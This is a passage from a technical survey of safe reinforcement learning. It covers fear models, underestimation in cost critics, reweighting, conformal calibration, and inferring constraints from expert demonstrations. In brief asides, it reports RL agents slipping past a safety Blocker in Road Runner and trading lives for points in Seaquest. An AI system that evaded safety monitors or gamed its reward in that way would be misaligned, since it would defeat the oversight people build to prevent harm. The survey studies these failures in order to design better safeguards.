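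As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues train a second network, the fear model, to estimate the probability $F(s)$ that a state leads to catastrophe within a set number of steps. When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm puts the states just before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, which is a form of reweighting. The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. The Q-network then learns from the target

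$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Agents with a fear model also did far better at Cart-Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, but only if the warning came early enough. In some runs with a short warning period, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to prevent it. Lipton and colleagues therefore extended the period to 20 steps. Leaving out the fear model and training the Q-network more often on past catastrophes did not help. An agent apparently needs to learn what leads up to a danger as well as the danger itself.

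The results on Atari games were mixed. Agents with a fear model lost fewer lives in Asteroids and scored higher, and in Freeway they learned to cross the road while ordinary agents scored nothing. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the agents with a fear model scored higher but died about as often as ordinary agents. Lipton and colleagues suspect that they had found policies that sacrifice lives for points, much as in Road Runner. A larger penalty might prevent this, but it could also reduce reward. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and the Atari setting of $\lambda=0.5$, this bound is 0.005. With $\lambda=40$, the setting for Adventure Seeker, it is 0.4, which is large given that the maximum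 average reward is 1.

### Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates

The noise bias that Gao and colleagues describe arises when an agent is over its budget. Many algorithms then update the cost critic on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the lowest estimated cost. Even if the errors in the individual estimates average out to zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{a'}\bigl(Q_C(s',a')+\epsilon_{a'}\bigr)\Bigr]\le\min_{a'}Q_C(s',a')$$

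Here $Q_C(s',a')$ is the true future cost of action $a'$ in the next state, and $\epsilon_{a'}$ is the error in its estimate. The inequality holds because the lowest estimate cannot exceed the estimate for the action with the lowest true cost, and the latter is correct on average.

For example, suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The lower estimate is 0.6 only if both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is $0.75\times0.4+0.25\times0.6=0.45$. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages almost exactly 0.4.

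*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the bias accumulates as the low value spreads to earlier states. If every step adds an error of 0.05 and the discount is 0.9, the total can reach $0.05\times(0.9+0.81+\dots)=0.45$. The problem is worse for agents that learn from data collected by other policies, because their initial estimation errors are larger. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still list biased cost estimates and exploration that ignores cost among the causes of violations in such agents.

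Underestimation does more harm in a cost critic than in a reward critic. If every reward estimate is too low by the same amount, the best action still has the highest estimate. But the agent compares its estimated cost with a fixed budget, as *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) notes, so the absolute value matters. With a budget of 25, a policy with a true cost of 26 and an estimated cost of 24 looks acceptable.

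Gao and colleagues looked for the bias in two standard algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian. Both adjust the policy in the direction that lowers the estimated cost, which Gao and colleagues argue has a similar effect to searching directly for the lowest-cost action. At various points in training, they compared the critic's estimates for a range of states with the true values, obtained by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaging the discounted costs. The estimates were consistently too low across the environments they tested. This comparison measures the gap but cannot by itself establish the cause, since a critic that lags behind a changing policy could also give estimates that are too low.

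This bias differs from optimistic extrapolation because it can affect a state that the agent has visited thousands of times. Extrapolation would lead the platform classifier to label the east ledge safe even if its training were free of noise and no agent ever acted on its output.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a case where the error arises without picking a minimum. Its critic estimates how many steps an agent needs to get back to a safe region. The true number is finite where the agent can return and jumps to infinity where it cannot. A neural network is a continuous function and cannot reproduce this jump, so it tends to extend the finite values to states from which the agent cannot return.

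The choice of remedy depends on this distinction. One way to counter the bias is to train two critics and use the higher estimate. Gao and colleagues found that this reduced the bias but did not remove it, because the two critics' errors were correlated. It may not help at all with extrapolation. Two classifiers trained on the same platform log could both return 1% at the east ledge, and the higher estimate would still be 1%.

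### What a memory of danger can cover

Gao and colleagues' own remedy, MICE, adds an extra cost near places where the agent has already been in danger. The algorithm stores the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited, in compressed form. It then finds the ten stored states closest to the current one and computes

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}}$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th stored state and $\xi$ is 0.001. The extra cost is largest when the current state matches the stored ones, and it falls off quickly with distance. A weight on this cost goes up when the critic's estimates are below the costs that the agent actually incurs and down when they are above. The weight also shrinks over time, so that the critic can settle on the true cost.

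In tests on four navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks with a speed limit, with ten million training steps per run, MICE exceeded the budget much less than the algorithms it was compared with and earned similar or higher rewards. On the locomotion tasks it stayed within the budget throughout training, and the gap between estimated and true cost approached zero. Replacing the memory with a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15 everywhere lowered rewards, and 5 led to more violations than 3. Raising every estimate therefore did not work as well as raising those near known dangers.

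The same formula shows why such a memory cannot help at the east ledge. Suppose the robot has stored ten visits to the west edge, and we measure distance in metres along the platform. The extra cost is about 3.2 at the west edge, 0.1 one metre away, 0.01 in the middle of the platform, and 0.005 on the east ledge, 19 metres away. The dangerous, unvisited ledge therefore gets half the extra cost of the harmless floor in the middle.

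MICE can also lose dangers that the agent has met, because its memory keeps unsafe states only from the previous version of the policy. Gao and colleagues do this to keep the memory relevant to the agent's current behavior, and they expect the memory to reduce forgetting. But if the agent completely avoids a hazard for one round of training, that hazard drops out of the memory. The danger buffer of Lipton and colleagues does not have this problem.

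Developers can also fill a memory with examples that the agent never experienced. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave an agent 38 short image sequences that approach a fatal state and 38 that do not. The agent then received a penalty whenever its last few observations resembled the fatal sequences closely enough. They tested it on a simulated pavement where death ends the episode without a negative reward, so an ordinary agent gets no signal to avoid it.

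The gains were small. Episodes lasted 115 steps on average for an ordinary agent, 129 for agents with a low penalty threshold, and 135 for those with a medium threshold. With a high threshold, where only a close match counts, they lasted 108 steps. None of the agents reached the goal more than occasionally. An earlier design that compared single images did worse, with episodes of only 61 steps, because it gave a small penalty at every step and the agent did best by dying early. The method also requires someone who knows the danger well enough to supply the 38 sequences.

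### Learning from earlier policies

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on a broader record of behaviour, drawn from a range of past policies. The network estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest unsafe one, giving a probability for each distance up to a fixed horizon. The agent receives this output as an additional input, so it can take the estimated distance to danger into account without a rule that forbids particular actions.

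Adding this network to CPO reduced the number of times a simulated hand dropped a pen during training from about 6,700 to 4,800, and the hand also got better at the task. In a driving simulator, the total cost of collisions fell from about 2,700 to 2,000, while the success rate rose from 9% to 47%. A version that learned only from the current policy's data helped less, which Mani and colleagues attribute partly to the wider range of states in the older data. Their method still discards data from the oldest policies when used with algorithms like CPO.

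They also documented lasting false alarms. They trained agents to cross a small grid-world island where stepping into the water ends the episode with a penalty. After a few early failures, an ordinary agent gave low values to nearly all states, including the safe ones, and spent its episodes moving back and forth between two or three squares. It avoided the water but did not reliably reach the goal. Agents also given the distance to the nearest water explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

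The distance estimates can also be wrong. If an episode contains no unsafe state, the method labels all its states as safe up to the horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in danger. An agent at the start of the track can no longer avoid the danger, but the danger is so many steps away that the network rates the agent's position as safe.

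## How much can reweighting and a stricter threshold repair?

The easiest repairs keep the data as it is. Developers can change how much each example counts in training, or how high the predicted danger must be before the agent holds back.

### Weighting, resampling and separate buffers

Weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss on every unsafe example by a weight $w$. If a share $q$ of the examples is unsafe, a constant prediction $p$ has the average loss

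$$L_w(p)=-wq\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and the best constant is

$$p^*=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}$$

In the platform log, $q$ is 0.01. A weight of 10 raises the best constant from 0.01 to 0.09, and a weight of 99 raises it to 0.5, because the 100 unsafe visits then have the same total weight as the 9,900 safe ones. A network that reverts to this constant on unfamiliar inputs would return 0.5 at the east ledge, and with any higher weight it would label the ledge unsafe. Kang and colleagues recommend this kind of design, in which the loss makes the default cautious.

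The network would also return 0.5 on the safe, unexplored floor next to the ledge. The log has no visits to either place, so no reweighting of the log can make the network distinguish them. Weighting only makes the robot more cautious everywhere it has not been.

Weighting also distorts predictions at familiar places, because it makes an ideal classifier predict odds of danger that are $w$ times the true odds. If one visit in 20 ends badly, the true odds are 1 to 19. A weight of 99 raises the predicted odds to about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. Developers have to undo the weighting before comparing the output with a budget.

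Oversampling draws unsafe examples more often during training. Drawing each one 99 times as often has the same effect on the average loss as giving it a weight of 99. Undersampling discards safe examples instead. To balance the platform log this way, the engineers would have to discard 9,800 safe visits, which hold most of the evidence about where the floor is safe.

When an agent keeps learning, the right weight changes as violations become rarer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a system that stores safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers and draws every training batch from both in a fixed ratio. If half of each batch is unsafe, the best constant prediction stays at 0.5 whether violations make up one step in 166 or one in 100,000. The unsafe buffer also guards against forgetting, as the fear model's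 danger buffer does.

Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, used two buffers to train an estimator of dangers that a simulated pendulum's safety monitor had missed. They report 37% fewer violations, but it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the buffers.

### A threshold based on the two harms

Let $H$ be the harm of a missed danger, $F$ the harm of a false alarm and $p$ the probability that an action is dangerous. Going ahead has an expected harm of $pH$, and holding back has an expected harm of $(1-p)F$. Holding back is better when

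$$p>\frac{F}{F+H}$$

The usual threshold of one half is therefore right only if both errors are equally bad. If a fall does 99 times as much harm as a detour, the threshold should be 0.01. If it does 999 times as much, the threshold should be 0.001.

Accuracy is misleading for the same reason, since it counts both errors equally. With $H=99F$, the classifier that flags nothing in the platform log causes total harm of $9{,}900F$ despite its 99% accuracy. The one that catches every danger and raises 200 false alarms causes only $200F$.

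For an ideal classifier, giving dangerous examples a weight of 99 and using a threshold of one half flags the same places as using no weighting and a threshold of 0.01. Developers who apply both the weight and the lower threshold act as if a fall were 9,801 times as bad as a detour.

Often nobody can quantify $H/F$. Saunders and colleagues suggest a practical alternative for their Blocker, the network that overruled catastrophic actions in Atari games. They would set the threshold very low at first, so that the Blocker stops many harmless actions, and then raise it until the agent can learn the game.

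The formula also assumes that $p$ is a real probability of danger, but at the east ledge $p$ only reflects how the network extrapolates. If the network reverts to 0.01 there, a threshold just below 0.01 keeps the robot off the ledge, along with all other unfamiliar ground. If the network extrapolates the log-odds in a straight line, a stricter threshold is useless. With log-odds of danger of $1-x$, where $x$ is the distance in metres from the west edge, the far end of the east ledge has the lowest predicted danger on the whole platform, so any threshold low enough to flag it would flag everything else too. Weighting does not change this order, because a weight of 99 adds 4.6 to the log-odds everywhere. At $x=19.5$, that raises the predicted danger from about one in a hundred million to about one in a million.

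### Weights lose their effect as a network fits its data

Large networks can classify every training example correctly, and reweighting the examples then has little effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 5,000 of each and weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either animal. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that a network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect.

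The same was true of images unlike the training data. Byrd and Lipton also tested the networks on photographs from eight other categories and on random noise. Nearly all the networks called the noise images cats, whatever the weights. Weighting may therefore be an unreliable way to set a cautious default, although none of these networks was a cost classifier.

The platform can illustrate the explanation, which Byrd and Lipton take from earlier theory on simpler networks. Suppose the closest visits on either side of the west ledge's border are an unsafe one at 0.9 metres and a safe one at 1.1 metres. Let the log-odds of danger be $k(b-x)$, where $b$ is the position of the learned boundary and $k$ is its steepness. Once every visit is on the correct side, the network can always lower the cross-entropy further by raising $k$. The loss then comes almost entirely from the two closest visits, and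 for large $k$ the best boundary is at about

$$b=1+\frac{\ln w}{2k}$$

With a weight of 99, the boundary moves about 5 centimetres towards the safe side when $k$ is 50, but only half a centimetre when $k$ is 500. In the limit of large $k$, the boundary depends only on where the examples are, not on their weights. Oversampling has the same weakness, since copies of an example add no new locations. This suggests that the old failures separate buffers preserve may matter more in the long run than the ratio in each batch.

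Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain the effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports later findings suggesting that weights can still matter when training stops after a finite number of steps, partly because they affect the margin, the distance between the boundary and the closest examples.

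Many networks are trained briefly enough for reweighting to still have an effect. Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 passes through the data before the most extreme example weights stopped affecting a language model, whereas developers usually train such a model for three or four. A penalty on large network weights also preserved some of the effect, but the size of the effect then depended on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the harm of a missed danger. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also helped, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

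Undersampling had a more lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the networks assigned more images to the other class, including more of the unfamiliar photographs and noise. Weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse this shift. They suggest undersampling as an alternative to weighting when the dataset is large enough. The platform log, with 100 unsafe visits, is probably too small for that.

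Saunders and colleagues gave safe and unsafe examples equal total weight when they trained the Blocker for Road Runner, the game in which an agent found a way to die that the Blocker missed. They list this weighting with the cleaned labels, so it applies to the corrected Blocker. They do not say whether they also weighted the examples for the early version that failed, so the case cannot show whether weighting would have prevented the failure. They list no weighting for Pong, and the Blocker still stopped every catastrophe there, so having only one unsafe observation in 166 may do little harm when the danger is simple.

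Weighting can also help other kinds of model. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the crashes of a simulated quadcopter from 25 unsafe flights and a similar or larger number of safe ones. They compared their own method, which uses the distance to known crashes, with several standard classifiers, with and without balanced weights. The only classifier that matched their method was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it did so only with balanced weights. A neural network did worse with or without them.

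Developers can also build the harms into the training targets, as Kang and colleagues did in their abstention experiment. Suppose a fall is as bad as 200 detours, and a network learns to predict the harm of going ahead and of holding back at each place. With squared error, its best constant predictions are $0.01\times200=2$ detours for going ahead and $0.99\times1=0.99$ for holding back, so a robot that relies on them holds back. Squared error has a best fit at finite weights, so the explanation for the fading effect does not apply here. But a robot that relies on these constant predictions still treats the ledge and the unexplored floor beside it alike.

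### How much can a clean record prove?

After these repairs, an engineer will want to know how many dangers the classifier still misses. If a test turns up no errors at all, a simple calculation called the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose each of $n$ independent trials has a probability $p$ of an error. The chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

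$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. So 300 episodes without a violation support an upper limit of 1% on the probability of a violation per episode. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 110,000 episodes, the rate reported for one simulated humanoid, would take about 330,000 episodes without a failure.

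Which trials count depends on the rate being estimated. Episodes can put an upper bound on how often the robot falls, but only unsafe examples can bound the share of dangers that a classifier misses, so the 9,900 safe visits in the platform log don't help with the miss rate. Luo points out that even a warning system that catches 30 dangers out of 30 has not shown a miss rate below 5%. A system that misses 5% of dangers would still catch all 30 with a probability of $0.95^{30}$, or 21%. Showing a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 catches without a miss.

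The trials also have to be independent. Successive positions in one run across the platform are nearly the same, so 10,000 visits from 100 runs are closer to 100 trials than to 10,000. The agent also must not change between testing and use. In Road Runner, a limit computed from the early frames would not have held after the agent found the gap in the Blocker.

### Calibrating the alarm on unsafe examples

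Conformal calibration uses a small set of unsafe examples to set the threshold so that the share of missed dangers stays below a target. Suppose a classifier gives each state a danger score, and the engineers have 19 unsafe examples that they did not use in training. They set the alarm threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores. A new unsafe state's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking of old and new scores. The alarm misses the state only if its score is the lowest of the 20, which has a probability of 5%.

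With $N$ examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee without raising the alarm everywhere is $1/(N+1)$. A target of 1% therefore needs at least 99 examples. With the same 99 examples and a target of 5%, the engineers could set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score and have fewer false alarms.

The reasoning holds even for a poor classifier, but it requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the old examples and the new one is equally likely. Luo tested this on a robot that picks up objects, counting a failed grasp as unsafe and using a network's predicted chance of success as the score. With a 5% target, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. When random numbers replaced the network's predictions, the miss rate still met its target, but false alarms rose to 90–95%.

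In a driver-warning system tested on recorded traffic, 50 to 70 unsafe examples were enough to keep the miss rate close to its target, with false alarms well below 1%. Luo's version of the proof is slightly looser and needs more than 19 examples for a 5% target, and about 30 worked well in practice. The threshold depends only on the unsafe examples, so class imbalance affects this guarantee only by making those examples hard to find.

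The conformal guarantee supports a 5% limit with only 19 examples, while the rule of three requires 59, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It is an average over all the sets of 19 examples that the engineers might have drawn, and some of those sets give a threshold that is too high. If the examples are independent and no scores are tied, the chance that a system calibrated on 19 examples misses more than 5% of dangers is $0.95^{19}$, or 38%. With 59 examples, it falls to just under 5%, which agrees with the rule of three.

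Luo argues that an average guarantee is good enough for individual drivers, who will rarely face more than one collision. It is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because the misses could be correlated, so many cars could fail together.

Calibration examples normally have to stay out of training, which is a drawback when there are so few. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lets labelled test data influence the training of a safety classifier and compensates with a more conservative test. Feldman and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each state by its distance to the nearest known failure. They prove that the same failures can then both define the danger region and set its size. With 25 failures, the lowest miss rate their method can guarantee is 1 in 26, or 3.8%.

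### Failures unlike the sample

The rule of three and conformal calibration are both valid only if future dangers resemble those in the sample. If the engineers calibrate an alarm on 19 falls from the west ledge, the 5% limit applies only to falls from that ledge. The alarm could miss every fall from the east ledge without violating the guarantee.

Feldman and colleagues tested a case much like this one. Their simulated quadcopter flew through a room with pillars on both sides, and its starting side affected which pillars it hit. They first calibrated a warning system to a 5% miss rate, using 25 crashes from flights that had all started on one side. The miss rate rose sharply as they moved more of the test flights to the other side. When a quarter of the flights in the calibration data had started on that other side, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix of starting points. So the calibration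 sample needs some failures of each kind, but their proportions don't have to match those in the test flights.

They also give a limit on the damage. If $\epsilon$ is the target miss rate, the actual rate is at most

$$\epsilon+\frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d-d^2)$$

where $d$ measures how much the new failures differ from the old ones, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Suppose a tenth of the robot's future falls are from the east ledge and the rest are like those in the sample, so that $d$ is 0.1. With 25 examples and a target of 5%, the limit rises to 23%. If all future falls are from the east ledge, $d$ is 1 and the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

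A calibrated alarm can cause this shift by itself. If the robot avoids every place the alarm flags, its remaining falls all happen in places the alarm misses. Feldman and colleagues tested this with a quadcopter controller that crashed in 52% of flights. Making the controller avoid the flagged region lowered the crash rate only to 32%, because the crashes moved to the corners of the obstacles. Switching to a recovery policy whenever a learned safety critic predicted danger left the crash rate at 50%.

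A different design lowered the crash rate to 14%. It used the original controller until the planned path entered the flagged region, then steered towards a recorded safe flight. Until the first alarm, the quadcopter behaved exactly as it had when the researchers collected the calibration data, so the alarm stayed reliable. These figures come from 50 test flights per method.

Luo notes that developers can recalibrate when conditions change, and that this is practical because most of the experiments needed only about 50 unsafe examples. On the platform, however, the new examples would have to include falls from the east ledge, the accidents the alarm is supposed to prevent.

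## What can be inferred when every example is safe?

Some logs contain only safe examples because the operator always stopped the robot before it fell or recorded only careful drivers. Neither reweighting nor conformal calibration can help with such a log, because reweighting needs unsafe examples to give more weight to and conformal calibration needs them to calibrate on.

The labels also leave the constraint undetermined. Suppose the engineers divide the platform into cells, and the robot has never entered ten of them. Each of the ten could be safe or unsafe, so $2^{10}=1{,}024$ different unsafe sets fit the log perfectly, from the empty set to all ten cells. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that if two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. The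 expert is the person or trained program that gives the demonstrations.

Researchers narrow the choice by using what they know about the expert's goal. If an expert in a hurry takes the long way round, something was probably wrong with the short way.

### What a detour reveals

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a cartoon of two bridges to show how safe examples can reveal a constraint. A lion occupies the lower bridge, so the expert takes the upper one, although it is longer. The simulator does not include the lion, so an agent trained there to reach the goal quickly takes the lower bridge. An observer who knows that the expert wants to arrive quickly, and sees it take the longer route, can infer that the lower bridge is forbidden without ever seeing the lion. Inferring a constraint from the reward and the expert's behaviour is the inverse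 of ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy given a constraint.

A small grid shows how much this adds. It has three rows and four columns, and each move up, down, left or right costs one step. The expert travels from B1 to B4 along the top row:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | visited | visited | visited | visited |
| **B** | start | ? | ? | goal |
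| **C** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Six cells remain unvisited, so 64 unsafe sets fit the demonstration. But the expert took five steps, and the straight route through B2 and B3 takes three. The expert would have gone that way if both cells were safe, so at least one must be unsafe, which leaves 48 sets. A route along row C also takes five steps, so the expert had no reason to prefer it, and we can't infer from the demonstration whether the cells in that row are safe.

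Suppose the expert then travels from A2 to C2 through A1, B1 and C1. This takes four steps, while the direct route through B2 takes only two, so B2 must be unsafe. The journey also shows that C1 and C2 are safe. Only B3, C3 and C4 are still in doubt, which leaves eight possible unsafe sets. Without the reasoning about shortcuts, the two demonstrations would have left 16.

C4 is like the east ledge. Going through C4 would not have shortened either journey, so the fact that the expert never went there is not evidence that it is dangerous. We can infer a danger from a detour only if the danger blocks a better route.

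### Finding the shortcuts

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. Its inputs are how the robot moves, what its motors can do, where each task starts and ends, and the quantity the expert minimised. Any trajectory that respects these known limits and has a lower value of that quantity than an optimal demonstration must break the unknown constraint.

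A computer can list all the shorter routes on a small grid, but a robot with continuous positions has infinitely many. Chou and colleagues sample them with hit-and-run, which treats a whole trajectory, with its positions and motor commands at every step, as a point in a high-dimensional space. The method starts from one lower-cost trajectory, picks a random direction and moves a random distance along it, without leaving the set of lower-cost trajectories. Repeating this many times spreads the samples evenly over the set. Kim and colleagues object that sampling evenly is difficult in high-dimensional problems.

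An integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, then combines the evidence. Let $O_i$ be 1 if cell $i$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The program looks for values that satisfy

$$\sum_{i\in\text{demonstration}}O_i=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{i\in\text{cheaper trajectory}}O_i\ge1$$

for every demonstration and every sampled trajectory. To find out which cells are certainly unsafe, the algorithm sets each unvisited cell to 0 in turn and checks whether a solution still exists. In the small grid, the two conditions are $O_{B2}+O_{B3}\ge1$ and $O_{B2}\ge1$. Setting B2 to 0 breaks the second condition, so B2 must be unsafe. B3 can take either value.

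A long shortcut is weak evidence because any of its cells could be the unsafe one. The algorithm therefore also samples trajectories that follow the demonstration except for a short stretch. If a trajectory differs at only one point, that point must be unsafe.

Chou and colleagues tested the reasoning on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. The grid was small enough to list the shorter routes without sampling. At the start, $2^{25}$ unsafe sets were possible, or about 34 million. These are the numbers that remained:

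| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trajectories only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| With inferred unsafe trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in only two cells. No task on this grid has a shortcut through just one of those cells, so further demonstrations could not show which of the three sets is correct.

Chou and colleagues also prove a general limit on the method. If an agent moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ in one step, only unsafe states within $\Delta x$ of the unsafe region's boundary can be identified with certainty. Evidence about a single state comes from a route that enters the region and immediately leaves, and such a route cannot reach the interior. Knowing the whole boundary would be enough for an agent that moves continuously, since it would have to cross the boundary to get inside. But the method often can't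 identify the whole boundary. When the cost is path length, no shortcut passes through just one unsafe cell along a long straight edge, so those cells stay uncertain.

In experiments by Chou and colleagues, the region that was certainly unsafe tended to be much smaller than the true unsafe region. An agent that avoided only the certain cells would therefore treat many unsafe cells as safe. Chou and colleagues labelled the remaining cells by preferring solutions in which neighbouring cells have the same label. This labelled every cell correctly for a U-shaped region with simple dynamics, but cells marked unsafe are no longer guaranteed to be unsafe.

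### The fewest constraints that explain the behaviour

Logical inference of this kind assumes that the expert always finds the best route. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace certainty with probability. They use the maximum-entropy model, in which an expert under the constraint $C$ follows a permitted trajectory $\xi$ with probability

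$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

and never follows a forbidden one. $R(\xi)$ is the trajectory's total reward, $\beta$ measures how strongly the expert prefers high reward, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted trajectories. Forbidding more trajectories makes $Z(C)$ smaller, which raises the probability of those that remain. The most likely constraint is the one that removes as much probability as possible without removing any demonstration.

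Suppose the expert in the small grid could choose only among the straight route, with a reward of −3, and the top and bottom routes, with −5 each. With $\beta=1$ and no constraint, the top route has a probability of $e^{-5}/(e^{-3}+2e^{-5})$, or about 11%. Forbidding the straight route raises this to 50%, and forbidding the bottom route as well raises it to 100%. If the expert was seen only on the top route, the constraint that best explains this is therefore one that forbids everything else.

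Scobee and Sastry note that without restrictions on the candidates, the most likely constraint always forbids every state and action that the expert did not demonstrate. Their algorithm therefore starts with no constraints and adds one state, action or feature at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit to the demonstrations, until the improvement falls below a threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the same trade-off between fit and the number of constraints as a penalty on the size of the constraint set, with a weight that the developer chooses.

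This preference for few constraints prevents many false alarms, but it is also optimistic, because it allows anything the demonstrations don't require it to forbid. In one test, Scobee and Sastry generated 100 demonstrations on a nine-by-nine grid, and the algorithm missed a real constraint against moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was at the bottom right, so an agent would rarely have moved that way even without the constraint.

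They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm inferred an obstacle in the middle of the space but missed some of its cells, and it added three constraints where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle at the risk of more false alarms. Scobee and Sastry observe that the inferred cells were enough to make visits to any part of the obstacle unlikely. That holds for someone walking between the same two points, but the learned constraints would let a robot enter one of the missing cells if it had to fetch something there.

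Anwar and colleagues extend the method to continuous states with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, which is near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. Training raises $\zeta$ along the demonstrations and lowers it along the trajectories of a policy optimized for reward under the current constraint. An extra term in the objective pushes $\zeta$ towards 1 on both sets of trajectories to keep the number of constraints small.

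They tested the network on two simulated walking robots with a forbidden region behind them. Walking backwards was easier than walking forwards, so the reward encouraged the robots to enter it. Agents trained with the learned constraint matched the expert, as did agents trained with an adapted imitation-learning method. Agents trained with a classifier that only separated the expert's trajectories from the unconstrained agent's did much worse.

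The imitation method's weakness appeared when the researchers transferred the constraints to a different robot and to a robot with two disabled legs. Only agents with the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method earned expert-level reward. Agents with the other two constraints committed no violations but earned less than an agent without any constraint, apparently because those constraints forbade too much. These tests show the benefit of preferring few constraints but not the harm it can do, because the only danger was one the reward-seeking policy was sure to find. Neither the expert nor that policy would have any reason to visit a place like the east ledge, so training would give $\zeta$ no information there.

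### Turning shortcuts into unsafe examples

A shortcut is known to be unsafe somewhere, but most of its states may be harmless. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, treat this as a problem of learning from positive and unlabelled data. The "positive" data are the demonstrated states, which are all safe, and the unlabelled data are the states on the shortcuts. Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

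1. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, and runs it from the starting point of each demonstration.
2. It discards the trajectories that earn less than the demonstration, with an adjustment for experts who are not quite optimal.
3. It measures how far each remaining state lies from the demonstrations and marks the distant ones as unsafe.
4. It trains a classifier on the demonstrated states and on all the states marked unsafe so far.

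The distance in the third step is the average distance to the $k$ nearest demonstrated states, where $k$ is between 1 and 3. A state counts as unsafe if

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s'\in\text{nearest }k}\operatorname{dist}(s,s')>d_r$$

The threshold $d_r$ sets how cautious the result is. At zero, almost every state the expert did not visit is marked unsafe when the policy reaches it. With a high threshold, a danger close to a demonstrated path goes unmarked. To reduce this problem, the algorithm also marks one more state on each trajectory, the one closest to the states already marked.

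The fourth step uses old unsafe states because the policy stops visiting a region once the classifier forbids it. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) describes how a network can then forget the region and label it safe again. Lipton and colleagues countered the same forgetting with a permanent danger buffer, but here the stored dangers are inferred from shortcuts instead of accidents.

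That companion method avoids the distance threshold but makes a stronger assumption, that the demonstrations are a random sample of the safe states. Let $f$ be the share of safe examples that come from demonstrations. A classifier trained to tell demonstrated states from the policy's states then estimates

$$P(\text{demonstrated}\mid s)=f\,P(\text{safe}\mid s)$$

so a state counts as safe if the estimate is above $0.5f$ instead of 0.5. With $f=0.4$, the threshold is 0.2. The equation requires the expert and the policy to behave alike wherever it is safe, which fails if the expert's detour takes it through different safe areas. This is why the distance-based version drops the assumption.

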